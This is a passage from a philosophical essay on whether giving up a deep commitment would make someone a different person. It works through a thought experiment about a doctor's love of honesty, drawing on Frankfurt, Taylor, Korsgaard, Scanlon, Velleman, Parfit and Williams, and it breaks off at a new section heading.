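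An unwilling addict would gladly take a pill to remove the craving. Frankfurt holds that someone who loves wholeheartedly can't deliberately take steps to end their love. If they could, either something had already undermined the love or it had never been wholehearted. So if the doctor loves honesty in this way, she refuses the second pill because she can't bring herself to take it, not because she has weighed the gains and losses. Someone who merely wants children might take a pill that removed the wish if they were offered enough money. If the doctor seriously considered such an offer for her pill, that would be a sign that something had changed.

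Frankfurt reaches this demanding account by stipulating that lovers never waver. This is a simplification, since even the doctor has presumably been tempted to lie at times. Frankfurt admits that real people are so ambivalent that often the most one can say is that part of them loves something and part of them doesn't.

The willing addict from Frankfurt's 1971 essay is a harder case, because he is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt could still deny that the man loves the drug, since he has no concern for the drug's own good and would probably accept another chemical with the same effect. His craving would also persist without his approval. As Scanlon says, it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. These replies seem right, but they show that being unable to do otherwise and being glad of it aren't enough to make a commitment part of who someone is,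 and that the other features of love are needed too.

Scanlon also doubts that the will is what makes such actions impossible. He discusses Frankfurt's example of Lord Fawn, a character in Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn thinks it would be a good idea to question an estate steward about his fiancée's behaviour, but when he tries, every feeling in him revolts and he can't continue. Scanlon's explanation is that Fawn sees an absolutely compelling reason to stop: he would be discussing such an intimate matter with a coarse man of low class. This kind of necessity is familiar from other decisions. Someone wondering whether to jump out of a moving car decides for himself whether broken bones count against jumping, but he isn't free to decide that they don't.

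This works less well for the mother. She concluded that adoption was best, and she may still think so while keeping the child. Scanlon allows that something can still seem like a reason after a person has judged that it isn't a good one, so he could say that the sight of her child seems to her a conclusive reason to keep it. But if her considered judgement still rejects that reason, her inability to give the child up looks more like the addict's inability. To tell whether it expresses who she is, we would want to know what she thinks of it on reflection. Taylor's theory centres on this kind of reflection.

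### Judging desires as worthy or base

Taylor welcomed Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their own desires, but thought it left something out. In "Responsibility for Self", he contrasts two ways of evaluating desires. The "simple weigher" works out how to get the most of what he wants. He might put off lunch to swim first, or choose between a holiday in the north and one in the south. The "strong evaluator" also judges the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, profound or superficial.

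For the simple weigher, wanting a thing is enough to make it good, but a strong evaluator can want something very much and still think it contemptible. They also reject desires for different reasons. A simple weigher who has to choose between lunch and swimming could have both if the pool opened later. Someone tempted to run from danger and leave a friend behind can't remove the conflict by rearranging the day, because courage consists partly in resisting such impulses.

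This is another way to distinguish the doctor from her frightened colleague. If the medical board stopped investigating complaints, he could lie without losing his licence, and nothing else would trouble him. Whatever the board does, the doctor can't lie to her patients and remain someone who deals honestly with them.

Strong evaluation bears on identity because it is about what kind of person to be. *Charles Taylor*, an In Due Course tribute by one of Taylor's co-authors, quotes his statement in "What Is Human Agency?" that our identity "is defined by our fundamental evaluations." Taylor thought that facts about someone's body, origins and abilities could also belong to their identity, but only if the person related to them in a certain way. Suppose two people grew up in the same mining town, and one regards moving to the city as a betrayal while the other regards it as just a move. The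 town is part of the first person's identity in a way that it isn't part of the second's.

Taylor thinks some strong evaluations are deeper than others. The doctor thinks gossip is petty, but she could probably change her mind about it without much disturbance. An evaluation seems to be fundamental when she normally judges other things by it. Taylor notes that when people ask whether it would be honest to use a tax loophole, they take the importance of honesty for granted. To ask whether honesty matters at all, they have to question the standard they usually rely on. He says of the evaluations closest to him that "shorn of them I would break down as a person."

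This explains why such a loss would be worse than ordinary disappointment. Someone who stops caring about honesty loses a way of deciding what is worth pursuing, whereas someone who stops wanting the prize just has one less thing to pursue. Taylor and his co-author also used the idea in an argument about freedom of conscience. According to In Due Course, they hold that religious beliefs deserve legal protection because they are among people's "meaning-giving beliefs and commitments", and that secular commitments of the same kind deserve it too.

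A utilitarian might reply that talk of nobility just describes ordinary wants in grander terms. Taylor considers a man who thinks his dignity is at stake in his struggle with overeating, until someone persuades him that he is suffering from a childish fear of punishment and that what matters is his cholesterol. Taylor agrees that the man could have been confused. But he suspects that even hard-headed utilitarians admire a life of clear-eyed calculation as higher than one of comfortable illusion, not just more satisfying. He doesn't claim to settle the dispute, though he thinks we would find a complete simple weigher too shallow to be a friend or a lover. That reaction would be some evidence of what we look for in people, but it wouldn't show that nobody could live as a simple weigher.

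Taylor's view also implies something like Frankfurt's distinction between love and addiction. Taylor says that some evaluations become "fixed and compulsive". The guilt about divorce in Watson's example would be one, and for Taylor the fact that it won't go away doesn't make it part of who the person is.

It is less clear that losing one fundamental evaluation would leave the doctor unable to function as a person. Taylor argues that people without any framework of strong evaluations would be in an "identity crisis". Arto Laitinen, in *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), suggests that this label may be misleading, since such people may know which individual they are but find that nothing seems to matter more than anything else. Like Watson's point about disowning all one's values at once, Taylor's claim doesn't show that the doctor needs honesty in particular.

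### Living up to a description

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard arrives at the topic of identity by asking why anyone is obliged to do anything. She starts, as Frankfurt does, from people's ability to step back from their desires. When the doctor feels an urge to give a patient false reassurance, she can ask whether to act on it. To answer, she needs a principle for deciding which urges give her reasons to act. Korsgaard thinks the principles people use express how they think of themselves.

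She calls such a self-conception a practical identity. A person usually has several, such as being a friend, a member of a religion or someone in a particular profession. A description counts only if the person values themselves under it. The doctor is also a car owner and a resident of her street, but these would be practical identities only if they mattered more to her than they do to most people.

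Practical identities give people reasons to act and obligations not to do what those identities forbid. A parent has a reason to get up when the baby cries and an obligation not to leave it alone in the house. If they went out anyway, they would fail to be what they value themselves as being. Korsgaard calls this a loss of integrity. "Integrity" can mean being whole or living up to one's standards, and she thinks the two meanings are connected because people become unified agents by governing themselves according to their principles.

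Korsgaard says that losing an identity of this kind can be as bad as death, or worse. She also recognises that people break their own rules all the time. An identity can survive a few lapses, such as one false reassurance at the end of a long shift. People know this, so they tell themselves they will do something just this once. But if the doctor kept lying to her patients every week, she would find it increasingly hard to value herself as someone they could believe.

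In Korsgaard's view, the doctor's obligation to be honest gets its authority from her reflecting on her impulses and endorsing a way of being. She doesn't need to first judge that honesty is nobler than comfort. She can also have this obligation and still be able to lie, since it would be odd to call honesty an obligation if she couldn't fail to be honest.

Scanlon raises a difficulty for any view on which such commitments get their authority from identity. Frankfurt wrote that people who betray what they love also betray themselves. In reply, Scanlon agrees that someone can only betray a beloved who is *their* beloved. But he thinks the thought of betraying her is devastating because she is the one they would betray, and that thoughts about one's own integrity are secondary and "a little too self-referential". It would be strange if the doctor, sitting beside a frightened man who had asked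 for the truth, worried mainly about remaining the kind of doctor she admired.

A defender of Korsgaard could say that the doctor needn't think about herself. She thinks about the man, and her practical identity explains why his question matters so much more to her than it would to a passing visitor. This seems a reasonable answer to the charge of self-absorption, but it leaves open whether he deserves the truth because of how she sees herself, or whether she sees herself that way because patients deserve the truth. Scanlon finds the appeal to one's own commitment less out of place with ideals than with people. He says he can't explain why, since people are more likely to have reasons for adopting an ideal than for loving someone, so one would expect more of an ideal's authority to come from those reasons.

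### Giving a commitment up

On all three views, the doctor could one day stop being committed to honesty, but the views differ on how much she could contribute to that change.

According to Frankfurt, she can't stop loving honesty by deciding to. Her love of it might fade after years in a hospital where everyone lies, or it might end when she learns what honesty does to some of her patients, but either change would happen to her will without her choosing it. As long as she loves honesty wholeheartedly, she can't set out to be rid of that love.

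Taylor gives the doctor a more active role. He thinks any formulation of what matters can in principle be revised, and that people are responsible for re-examining even their deepest evaluations. He doesn't think they simply choose new ones. The standards they would normally use are the ones in question, so they have to rely on a sense of what is important that they can't yet put into words. This is difficult and painful, and most people would rather adopt the formulations they hear from others. If the doctor re-examined her commitment and concluded that she had confused honesty with bluntness, she would have changed that commitment by thinking about it.

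Korsgaard's account makes it easiest to give up an identity. A person can leave a profession, a church or a marriage, and may stop valuing themselves under the description that went with it. She also thinks people should give up an identity when it conflicts with a more fundamental one. A soldier may value himself as someone who obeys orders, but he should refuse an order to massacre civilians because he is a human being first. Her argument that everyone must value their humanity is meant to explain why that identity isn't optional. If the doctor retired, many of her obligations to patients would end. Whether she remained committed to honesty would depend on whether she had valued herself as an honest doctor or as an honest person.

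### Being wrong about one's own commitments

Frankfurt stresses that people can be wrong about what they love. He says the will is as real as anything outside us, and that the truth about it doesn't depend on what we think or wish. It is hard to know what we can bring ourselves to do until the moment comes. The doctor might sincerely believe she could never deceive a patient, and then discover in an awkward interview about a failed trial that she can do it comfortably. She might also be right that she loves something but wrong about what it is like or what loving it will require.

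In Taylor's view, mistakes about ourselves are more complicated, because how we describe our motives partly shapes them. When the man who overeats accepts that he is only worried about his health, his shame disappears or changes, and his wish to control himself becomes a different kind of wish. But the account he has accepted may still be false. Taylor thinks the deepest evaluations are the hardest to be clear about and the most open to illusion. So the doctor can't check her account of what honesty means to her against a fixed fact, because what it means to her can change as she describes it, but her account can still be more or less truthful.

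Korsgaard leaves less room for error about which practical identities a person has. Bilgrami's *Identity* distinguishes subjective identity, which comes from characteristics a person identifies with, from objective identity, which comes from characteristics the person may not identify with. Korsgaard's practical identities are subjective. Someone could have one without ever putting it into words, and could be badly wrong about what it requires, but it would be puzzling to say that a woman valued herself as a doctor if she had no tendency to think of herself as one. Frankfurt's view is mixed, because a person must be wholeheartedly behind a love but can be behind it without having an accurate opinion about it.

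### Attitudes that seem to come from outside

All three philosophers claim that some of the things in a person's mind are more truly theirs than others. Frankfurt goes furthest. He denies that a father with a sudden desire to kill the son he loves has any reason to do it, much as Watson denied that the mother in his example values drowning her child. Frankfurt says that if a person dissociates themselves from a desire, it becomes an "outlaw" with no place among their preferences.

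Scanlon thinks two questions are easily confused. One is whether an attitude counts towards our assessment of a person, for example when we blame or admire them. The other is whether the attitude is their own in the sense of making them who they are. He suggests that Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from questions like the first towards an ideal of psychological health.

Scanlon thinks that, for purposes of assessment, more of people's attitudes belong to them than they would like. He describes a man who sincerely believes that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them when he makes plans, because they never occur to him spontaneously. She would appreciate the effort if she knew of it, but she could reasonably wish it weren't necessary, and it would be odd to tell her that his spontaneous indifference isn't really his. In another example, a teacher hates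 a pupil's father and wants to keep the girl out of the leading role in the school play. The teacher may disapprove of this desire completely, yet the pleasure the father would take in seeing his daughter on stage keeps seeming to the teacher like a reason to prevent it.

Cases like these make "outlaw" desires look less like twitches or seizures. We may learn little about a person from a strange impulse that comes from nowhere, but we learn quite a lot from a grudge that shapes what they notice and what seems to them worth doing, even if they never act on it. This doesn't show that the grudge is a constitutive commitment, since the teacher would be delighted to lose it and would be no less themselves without it. But these cases suggest that an attitude can still be a person's own even if they reject it.

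People also worry about attitudes that others have put into them. Frankfurt thinks the origin of an attitude doesn't matter. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them, and thinks what counts is that people take responsibility for what they find in themselves. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about moral assessment. He thinks that if a neuroscientist made someone feel a moment's hatred by stimulating his brain, we would learn nothing interesting about him, since anyone would react the same way. But if she changed him so that from then on he felt angry whenever certain people did well, he would have become a worse person, just as if a bitter disappointment had caused the change.

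Zhang is more concerned with how people acquire their values. In the account of thick valuing, a person's values partly make up their practical identity, but they may still not be the person's own. Like other writers, Zhang holds that people may acquire values in a way that stops them from developing or using the ability to evaluate those values and how they acquired them. People who act on such values act inauthentically, even though the values are part of who they are.

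Suppose someone had secretly given the doctor a pill at medical school that made her love honesty, and she has now loved it for twenty years and organised her career around it. Frankfurt would count that love as hers as long as she is wholehearted about it. By Zhang's standard, the answer depends on what else the pill did. If she can still ask whether honesty is worth so much, and has asked and decided that it is, there seems little to object to. If the pill also made her unable to consider that question, her honesty would be part of her practical identity but not authentically hers.

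This result is awkward for Frankfurt, because he holds that a sane person can't even regard certain choices as open. Being unable to consider a question can be a sign of deep commitment or of damage, and the two may look much the same to other people, and perhaps to the person themselves.

### The doctor again

None of the three theories gives a reason to object to the first pill. The doctor doesn't care about the prize in Frankfurt's sense. In Taylor's terms, the doctor may think her ambition is vain, or she may only be weighing a prize against her sleep. She doesn't value herself as a prizewinner, so she loses no practical identity by giving up the desire. All three theories can also explain why she refuses the second pill, if we describe her in the right way. To tell the theories apart, we need to put her in harder situations.

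Suppose a woman decides, after several days of thought, to tell a dying man that his scan was clear, because she believes he would be better off hearing that. At his bedside, she finds that she can't say it. Frankfurt would say that if she endorses this inability, honesty is one of the limits that make her who she is, even though she had decided to lie. If she is dismayed and wishes she could get the words out, her inability is more like a phobia.

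Taylor would ask what her inability to lie expresses. She had judged that telling the man the truth would be cruel, and if this was her deepest view, the inability may be left over from her training, like the guilt about divorce. But at the bedside she may have realized that truthfulness matters to her in a way her earlier reasoning had missed. Feeling relieved wouldn't show which explanation is right, because people can also be relieved when an old habit saves them from doing something difficult.

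On Korsgaard's view, the answer depends on how the doctor values herself, not on whether she was able to tell the lie. If she values herself as a doctor whose patients can believe her, lying would have cost her some integrity, and her mistake was planning to do it. If she has come to value herself as someone who comforts the dying, she may have let herself down by saying nothing.

The disagreement is sharper if she has a good enough reason to take the second pill. Suppose someone offers her, in return, a cure for the disease her patients are dying of. She loves them, or at least cares very much what happens to them, and after a terrible night she takes the pill.

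By Frankfurt's strict definition, this shows that the doctor didn't love honesty wholeheartedly, since someone who did couldn't have taken a step to end it. He could say that she loved something else more, but he couldn't count honesty among the limits of her will. Taylor could see it as a noble sacrifice, judged by the standards she held when she made it. Korsgaard could say that two of the doctor's practical identities conflicted and that she gave up the less fundamental one. For Taylor and Korsgaard, then, honesty could have been part of who the doctor was, and she could still have given it up knowingly and for a good reason.

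## Would a person who lost the commitment really be someone else?

Suppose the doctor has taken the second pill in exchange for the cure. The next morning, a woman with her face, memories and medical licence tells a dying man that his scan was clear, and she feels no discomfort about it. The doctor had said she would no longer be herself. Whether she was right depends on what "must" means in "I must value honesty in order to be myself".

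Someone who says she wouldn't be herself without her commitment to honesty might mean that she can't help valuing it, that anyone who didn't value it would be a different person from her, or that giving it up would be a betrayal of herself. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. A man who has been terrified of dogs all his life can't help wanting to avoid them, yet he would be the same man after successful therapy, and nobody would say he had betrayed himself by getting it. A politician who drops his principles for a seat in the cabinet may well betray himself, although he could have turned the offer down and is plainly the same man as before.

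### Defining the person by the commitment

The claim that she would be a different person has a problem on either meaning of "herself". If "herself" is short for "the doctor who won't lie to her patients", then she can't stop valuing honesty and still be herself, but only in the sense that a bachelor can't marry and still be a bachelor. This follows from the description alone, so we learn nothing about what could happen to her. If "herself" refers to the living individual, the claim seems false. People lose their religion, or leave a party they would once have gone to prison for, and still live in the same house and feel embarrassed by their old letters.

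Part of the claim's appeal may come from a confusion about scope, meaning how much of a sentence the word "necessarily" covers. Let I(x) mean that x has the practical identity of a truthful doctor, and let V(x) mean that x values honesty. The sign □ means "necessarily", or "in every possible situation". Then this is true:

□ (for every x, I(x) → V(x))

In words, necessarily, whoever has this identity values honesty. Call the doctor d. She has the identity, so it follows that she values honesty. But her claim requires something stronger:

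□ (d exists → V(d))

This means that she values honesty in every possible situation in which she exists, and that doesn't follow. The necessity in the true statement applies to the link between having the identity and having the value, whereas in the doctor's statement it applies to her. Similarly, all bachelors are necessarily unmarried, and Tom is a bachelor, but Tom isn't necessarily unmarried. He could marry, and he would then stop being a bachelor without ceasing to exist.

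An extra premise would make the inference valid:

□ (d exists → I(d))

The doctor existed when she was four and wasn't a doctor, so she can exist without being a truthful doctor. If she couldn't, she would value honesty in any situation in which she existed. Someone could reply that the identity becomes essential to her once she acquires it. They would then have to explain why she could exist for twenty-five years without it but not for a day after losing it.

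The link between the identity and the value needn't be true by definition. We could describe her identity as that of a good doctor. Whether a good doctor must be honest with patients is a real question, since many doctors used to think that kindness required them to hide a cancer diagnosis. So the claim that nobody can be a good doctor without valuing honesty could be both true and informative, and Korsgaard's account of practical identity needs claims of this sort. The point about scope still holds, though, because the woman could stop being a good doctor and go on existing.

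### The Russian and his wife

The doctor's claim, taken as a claim about the individual, is most plausible on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival comes in degrees. John Locke held that memory connects a person with their earlier self. Velleman (2020) points out in *Self to Self* that, on Locke's view, a prince and a cobbler could exchange all their beliefs, loves and ideals and still survive, provided each remembered his own past. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit counts lasting desires and character traits as well as memory. He gives some traits more weight, especially those that distinguish a person from others and those they value in themselves.

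Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who asks as only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

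Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. There are exceptions when his judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs a friend for the cigarettes he told her to withhold. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that if his wife still feels bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the middle-aged man can't release her from it. Her position is like that of someone who made a promise to a friend who then died.

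Parfit thinks an event within a life can be like a death in some ways and not in others, and he doesn't say that she is a widow. He also thinks no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins. A historian might similarly divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. If a man said that only his past self had robbed the bank this morning, Parfit thinks we could plausibly answer that it was him.

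The young man's precautions also make sense only if he would survive losing his ideals. The older man inherits the estates because he is the heir, and the document binds him because he signed it. If losing his ideals literally killed him, he would not need to guard against keeping the land afterwards. It seems better to read him as asking his wife to stay loyal to his ideals whatever he later says, and as telling her how much they matter to him.

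*Reasons and Persons* presents the wife's way of thinking sympathetically, but *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows and that his world might be far harder to live in than he supposes. Some complications are easy to see. The wife still lives with the older man and can wrong him. If she regards him as a stranger who has taken her husband's place, it is unclear what she owes him when he falls ill. He could also do as the young man did and make her promise to ignore any return of his youthful enthusiasm, which would leave her with conflicting obligations to two husbands.

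On Parfit's view, what the doctor says is partly true. She would lose overnight a trait she prizes and that sets her apart from many of her colleagues, so the woman on the ward the next day would have less of what matters in survival. But she would keep nearly all her memories, her skills, her affection for her sister and her concern for her patients. The loss would be closer to a death for someone who had organised their whole life around one ideal and cared about little else.

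### Agamemnon after Aulis

Frankfurt once used language almost as strong as the young Russian's. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander who has to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia at Aulis for the sake of his army. Frankfurt thought Agamemnon's love for his daughter and his love for his army equally defined his nature, so giving up either meant betraying himself. He wrote that, in a sense, the person Agamemnon had been no longer exists, and that this is why such tragedies rarely have sequels.

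Velleman's "Identification and Identity" (2001) objects that the story continues after the sacrifice: Agamemnon comes home from the war and his wife, Clytemnestra, murders him. The legend would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed his daughter no longer existed by then. Clytemnestra's revenge makes sense only if she is killing the man who killed Iphigenia, so her view of her husband is the opposite of the Russian's wife's view of hers.

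The doctor's phrase also sounds less convincing when people apply it to themselves in detail. Velleman quotes a writer who describes himself as a forty-year-old with two aging, sick parents and sons aged six and four, and says he is "essentially such a man". Velleman wonders whether the writer still believed this in his sixties, when his parents had died and his sons had grown up. Frankfurt wouldn't count a man's age as part of his essence, but he might count love for his wife and pity for his parents. Velleman doubts that these are essential either, because if the writer fell in love with someone else and left home, his wife would still think he was the man she had married.

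Velleman complains that Frankfurt gives no convincing example of someone who becomes a different person through a change of heart, and no argument that this could happen. He suspects that readers accept the idea because they would like it to be true. Most people are sometimes angry with those they love, and they may be afraid that the anger will destroy the love. They would find it comforting to believe that the love is part of their nature and can't be lost.

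Velleman supports this diagnosis with one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The man told Freud that his hostile thoughts were entirely foreign to him. In Freud's account, he became ill because he kept the hatred apart from the love. Velleman thinks the man should have accepted that he felt both, and he worries that Frankfurt's advice to dissociate oneself from unwelcome desires resembles the illness more than the cure. As Velleman acknowledges, Frankfurt recommends consciously rejecting such desires, not repressing them. One patient's case is also weak evidence about everyone else, and wishing that something were true doesn't make it false. But if Velleman is right about the wish, we have less reason to believe the doctor's claim because it feels true to so many people.

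In Velleman's view, the word "self" indicates that someone is thinking about themselves as "me", rather than naming a core of motives, and what they are thinking about varies with the context. A person's past and future selves are the people whose experiences they can remember or anticipate from the inside. A person's self-image, by contrast, is their picture of what they are like, and certain motives can be so central to it that it would fall apart without them. When that happens, people say they no longer know who they are, but they still know their names, and neither they nor anyone else doubts that they are the same people as before.

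A philosopher told Velleman about Christian fundamentalists in an introductory class who felt that a discussion of same-sex marriage threatened their identities. If changing their minds would literally end them, they could refuse to consider the arguments on grounds of self-preservation. Velleman says instead that the students think of themselves as Christians first and base many of their other beliefs about themselves on that. Changing their minds would force them to revise many of these beliefs, and for a while they would lose their grasp of who they were. He grants that they may be justified in resisting such an upheaval to some extent, but less than if their lives were at stake.

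In his reply, Frankfurt gives up the literal claim that a person who lost the commitment would be someone else. Enríquez (2017), in *Harry Frankfurt on identification and identity*, reports that Frankfurt took the blame for some of the confusion, because he had described his interest in identity as metaphysical. He said he had meant "essential nature" only in a familiar, everyday sense. He gave the example of a murderer who has a change of heart and stops killing. The man's will has changed shape, and in the everyday sense he has become another person, though he is still numerically the same one. To avoid further misunderstanding, Frankfurt recommended keeping this sense of "nature" out of philosophy.

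So the two philosophers agree that the woman on the ward is the doctor, but they disagree about what she has lost. For Velleman, a motive is essential to someone only because it is central to how they think of themselves. That fits the students, but it would leave out a nurse who has never thought of herself as especially honest, yet would be unable to look a patient in the eye and lie. If she lost that trait, she might not need to revise her picture of herself, but the people who relied on her would notice an enormous change. Frankfurt can say that the shape of her will has changed, whatever she thinks about it, and this seems the better description of her case.

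It is less clear that an altered will matters in the way Frankfurt first claimed. He argued that people have compelling reason not to oppose the concerns that define them, because doing so would cause "drastic psychic injuries". People can suffer injuries without ceasing to exist, so this argument can survive his reply to Velleman. But the strength of the reason then depends on how bad the injury would be. The murderer who reforms also changes the shape of his will, and nobody would advise him not to reform.

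### Saying "I can't"

The doctor could drop the claim that she would be someone else and say only that she can't bring herself to give up honesty. Bernard Williams wrote several essays about people who say "I can't" about something they are physically able to do. *Moral incapacity* (Williams, 2010) is about incapacities that themselves express a person's moral life. We refer to them when we say, usually as praise, that someone wasn't capable of acting in a certain way.

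Williams approaches these incapacities through the word "must". When someone at a party says "I must go now", they may mean "I must go now if I'm to get to the film", and they could stay by giving up the film. But sometimes a person concludes that they must do something, and the conclusion doesn't depend on any goal they are willing to give up. Williams calls this practical necessity. If the doctor must tell the truth in this sense, she can't do otherwise.

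On his account, the incapacity is moral and not merely psychological because of its connection with deliberation. Someone with a fear of heights may decide that he ought to climb the ladder and then find that his fear prevents him. The doctor thinks about what it would be to tell her patient that his scan was clear, and concludes that she can't. Her incapacity expresses that conclusion, which also distinguishes her from the woman who had decided to lie and found at the bedside that she couldn't.

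*Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) discusses three difficulties for this account. First, a sceptic may doubt that the person is really incapable. Second, someone might have two moral incapacities that conflict, like a doctor who can't lie to a patient but also can't break a promise to the patient's wife to keep the diagnosis from her husband. Third, some people seem incapable of an action even though they have never deliberated about it, and perhaps couldn't. The paper answers the second difficulty by saying that each incapacity holds other things being equal, and argues that this is still a real necessity. It answers the third by saying that it is enough if the person could have deliberated. This seems right about the nurse, who has never considered lying but would probably reach the same conclusion as the doctor if she did. Someone who has never thought of an action may be less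 capable of it than someone who has considered it and called it unthinkable.

The sceptic's doubt is harder to answer. Ohta's *Reasons and the form of practical identity* illustrates Williams's view with Shusaku Endo's novel *Silence*, about Rodrigues, a Portuguese Jesuit priest in Japan when Christianity is outlawed. Officials want him to trample on an image of Christ. He could easily do it by accident, and might well succeed if he tried to do it deliberately. On Ohta's interpretation, he thinks it through and concludes that he can't, because he would lose at least a very important part of the person he is, but he does trample on the image at the climax of the novel.

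Perhaps he had been able to step on the image all along and was wrong about himself. Perhaps he really was unable to do it until weeks of persecution changed him. Or perhaps his commitment remained and he came to a different view of what it required, since he hears Christ tell him to trample just before he steps on the image. An observer would see the same act in each case, so the fact that he eventually did it doesn't settle whether he could have done it a month earlier.

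Williams says that incapacities like these limit a person's character but "can also partly constitute its substance". The doctor's incapacity can be part of her character now without being permanent. Ohta stresses that such necessities are contingent and vary with history and culture, and that a practical identity has no unchangeable core. So if the doctor says that she can't give up honesty, she may be right about her current will. Saying that she could never give it up would be a prediction, and a much riskier claim.

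### Reasons to go on living

In "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams connects character with survival more directly. He uses the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a person's life meaning and give them a reason to go on living. They can be as ordinary as bringing up a child or looking after an orchard. He writes that such projects provide the "motive force" that propels someone into the future, and that they are "a condition of his having any interest in being around". If the doctor's honesty were part of a ground project, losing it could leave her with less reason to live.

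Frankfurt answers, "Surely Williams has it backward." He thinks Williams describes people who are seriously depressed and need a push to get from one moment to the next. Most people want to stay alive without needing any reason to, presumably because natural selection has made them love living. They look for worthwhile projects because they will be alive anyway and would rather not be bored. We accept that a man who fought off an attacker had a reason to defend himself without knowing his plans for next year. Frankfurt says that even people so miserable that they want to die would prefer to end the misery and go on living.

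Frankfurt seems to be right about the man and the attacker. Williams has a partial answer, because he says in the same essay that a good sign of a life having a point is that the question of its point doesn't arise. If so, we wouldn't expect contented people to mention their projects when explaining why they want to live, and their silence doesn't show that the projects are no part of the reason. We could test the disagreement by looking at people who have lost everything they cared about and are not depressed. If they still wanted to live, Frankfurt would be right, but such people may be hard to find.

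Whether Williams or Frankfurt is right may not matter to the doctor's claim. Suppose Williams is right, and after the pill she can see no reason to go on. She is still alive and asking what to do with the rest of her life, which she couldn't do if she had ceased to exist. If Frankfurt is right, her love of living will keep her the same person, whatever else she has stopped caring about. Williams shows how much someone could lose by losing a commitment, which gives her a strong reason to protect hers, but he doesn't show that she would become someone else.

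### Changing a little at a time

Pills make the change sudden, but in real life people more often come to value new things over years, sometimes deliberately. Two recent accounts of how this happens support different conclusions about the doctor.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them. Her best-known examples are becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Such an experience can teach someone what it is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and it can also change what they most care about. Paul argues that people therefore can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and working out how much they would value it.

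Suppose the doctor could take a job for life in a hospice whose staff believe in comforting the dying with kind falsehoods. She now assigns a value of −40 to staying there and coming to share their outlook, but if she went, she might come to value that same outcome at +30. To calculate D(a), the expected desirability of taking the job, she has to decide whether V(o), the value of that outcome, should be her present value or her later one, and the choice between them can reverse the decision. She also can't be confident about the +30, because she has never lived with that outlook. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask instead whether they want to find out who they will become.

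The puzzle about which values to use depends on the doctor remaining the same person, though "who I will become" could suggest that she would be handing her life to a stranger. If the later values belonged to someone else, she could treat them like any other person's tastes, and choosing which values to use would not be especially difficult. But she will be the one living in the hospice, and she may enjoy it, so her present disapproval doesn't obviously settle the matter.

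Agnes Callard thinks it is a mistake to put so much weight on a single moment of choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards having a value they can't yet fully appreciate. A student takes a class in classical music because she wants to come to love it. At first she may need ordinary incentives, such as a good grade or the teacher's approval, to stay awake during the symphonies. But she also has a dim sense that the music is worth more than she can hear in it, and she hopes eventually to have the better reasons that music lovers already have. Callard calls such two-part reasons "proleptic", because they anticipate a value the person is still acquiring.

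The doctor may have learned honesty this way. As a student she might have told patients the truth because her supervisors insisted on it, while suspecting that they understood something she didn't, and then seen the point for herself ten years later. No new person replaced the student during those years, and any date chosen for a replacement would be arbitrary. Parfit could say that the connection with the student weakened by degrees. But numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, so it can't consist in a long series of small changes in what someone values.

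A commitment can be lost in the same way, even if Frankfurt is right that the doctor can't set out to be rid of it. Suppose she goes to the hospice only to learn what comfort is worth to the dying, which her love of honesty doesn't rule out. She learns this little by little, and after several years she finds that she can leave a frightened man with a false hope and think it was the right thing to do. She couldn't have done that on the day she arrived. Yet she was able to take every step that led there, and she took some of them to become a better doctor. So a person can truly say "I can't" about a change and still bring most of it about without noticing.

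### Betraying oneself

It would be odd to accuse the doctor in the hospice of betraying herself. She may have been wrong to change her mind, but she acted on her belief in honesty while she held it, and she didn't give it up for some trivial gain. Suppose another doctor, just as committed to honesty, agrees to take the second pill for enough money to buy a holiday house. She ends up valuing honesty as little as the first doctor does, but she does seem to have betrayed herself. If a third doctor lost the same value through a stroke, nobody would blame her.

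So self-betrayal depends on how someone gives up a commitment as well as on what they lack afterwards. Frankfurt attributes some self-betrayals to "a shallow indulgence", and the doctor with the holiday house fits his description. She accepted the offer even though she still believed that her patients' trust was worth far more than a view of the sea.

The charge of self-betrayal applies to what a person values and not to everything she wants, however badly she wants it, because she has to fall short of a standard she accepts. If the doctor stopped trying for her prize out of laziness, she would leave a desire unsatisfied, and she might be cross with herself. But she could decide that she no longer wanted the prize, and then she would have nothing left to complain about, because she doesn't judge herself by it.

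The doctor who takes the pill in return for the cure is harder to judge. Frankfurt thought that Agamemnon would betray himself whichever love he sacrificed. If that is possible, someone can betray themselves while doing the best thing they can. It seems reasonable to say that the doctor gave up part of herself for the cure and would do it again, or that she did not betray herself because she was faithful to something she cared about just as much.

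On either description, when the doctor says that she must value honesty in order to be herself, her most defensible meaning is that she would be failing herself if she gave it up lightly. This "must" is weaker than it sounds, because she may be able to give honesty up, she would be alive and numerically the same person afterwards, and a good enough cause could outweigh her reason to keep it. She may also be unable to bring herself to give it up as things stand, but that is a separate fact about her will, since many people who could betray themselves for a holiday house would be right to think that they mustn't.

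Her reason also depends on standards she holds now. If someone offered her an antidote after she had taken the pill, she would remember that she used to think of lying to patients as a betrayal, but she would no longer think so. She may then have no reason to go back, as John Wentworth's view implies. Any reason she did have would have to come from something the pill left alone, such as her concern for her patients, who have started to doubt what she tells them.

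## Do people treat these commitments differently from preferences?

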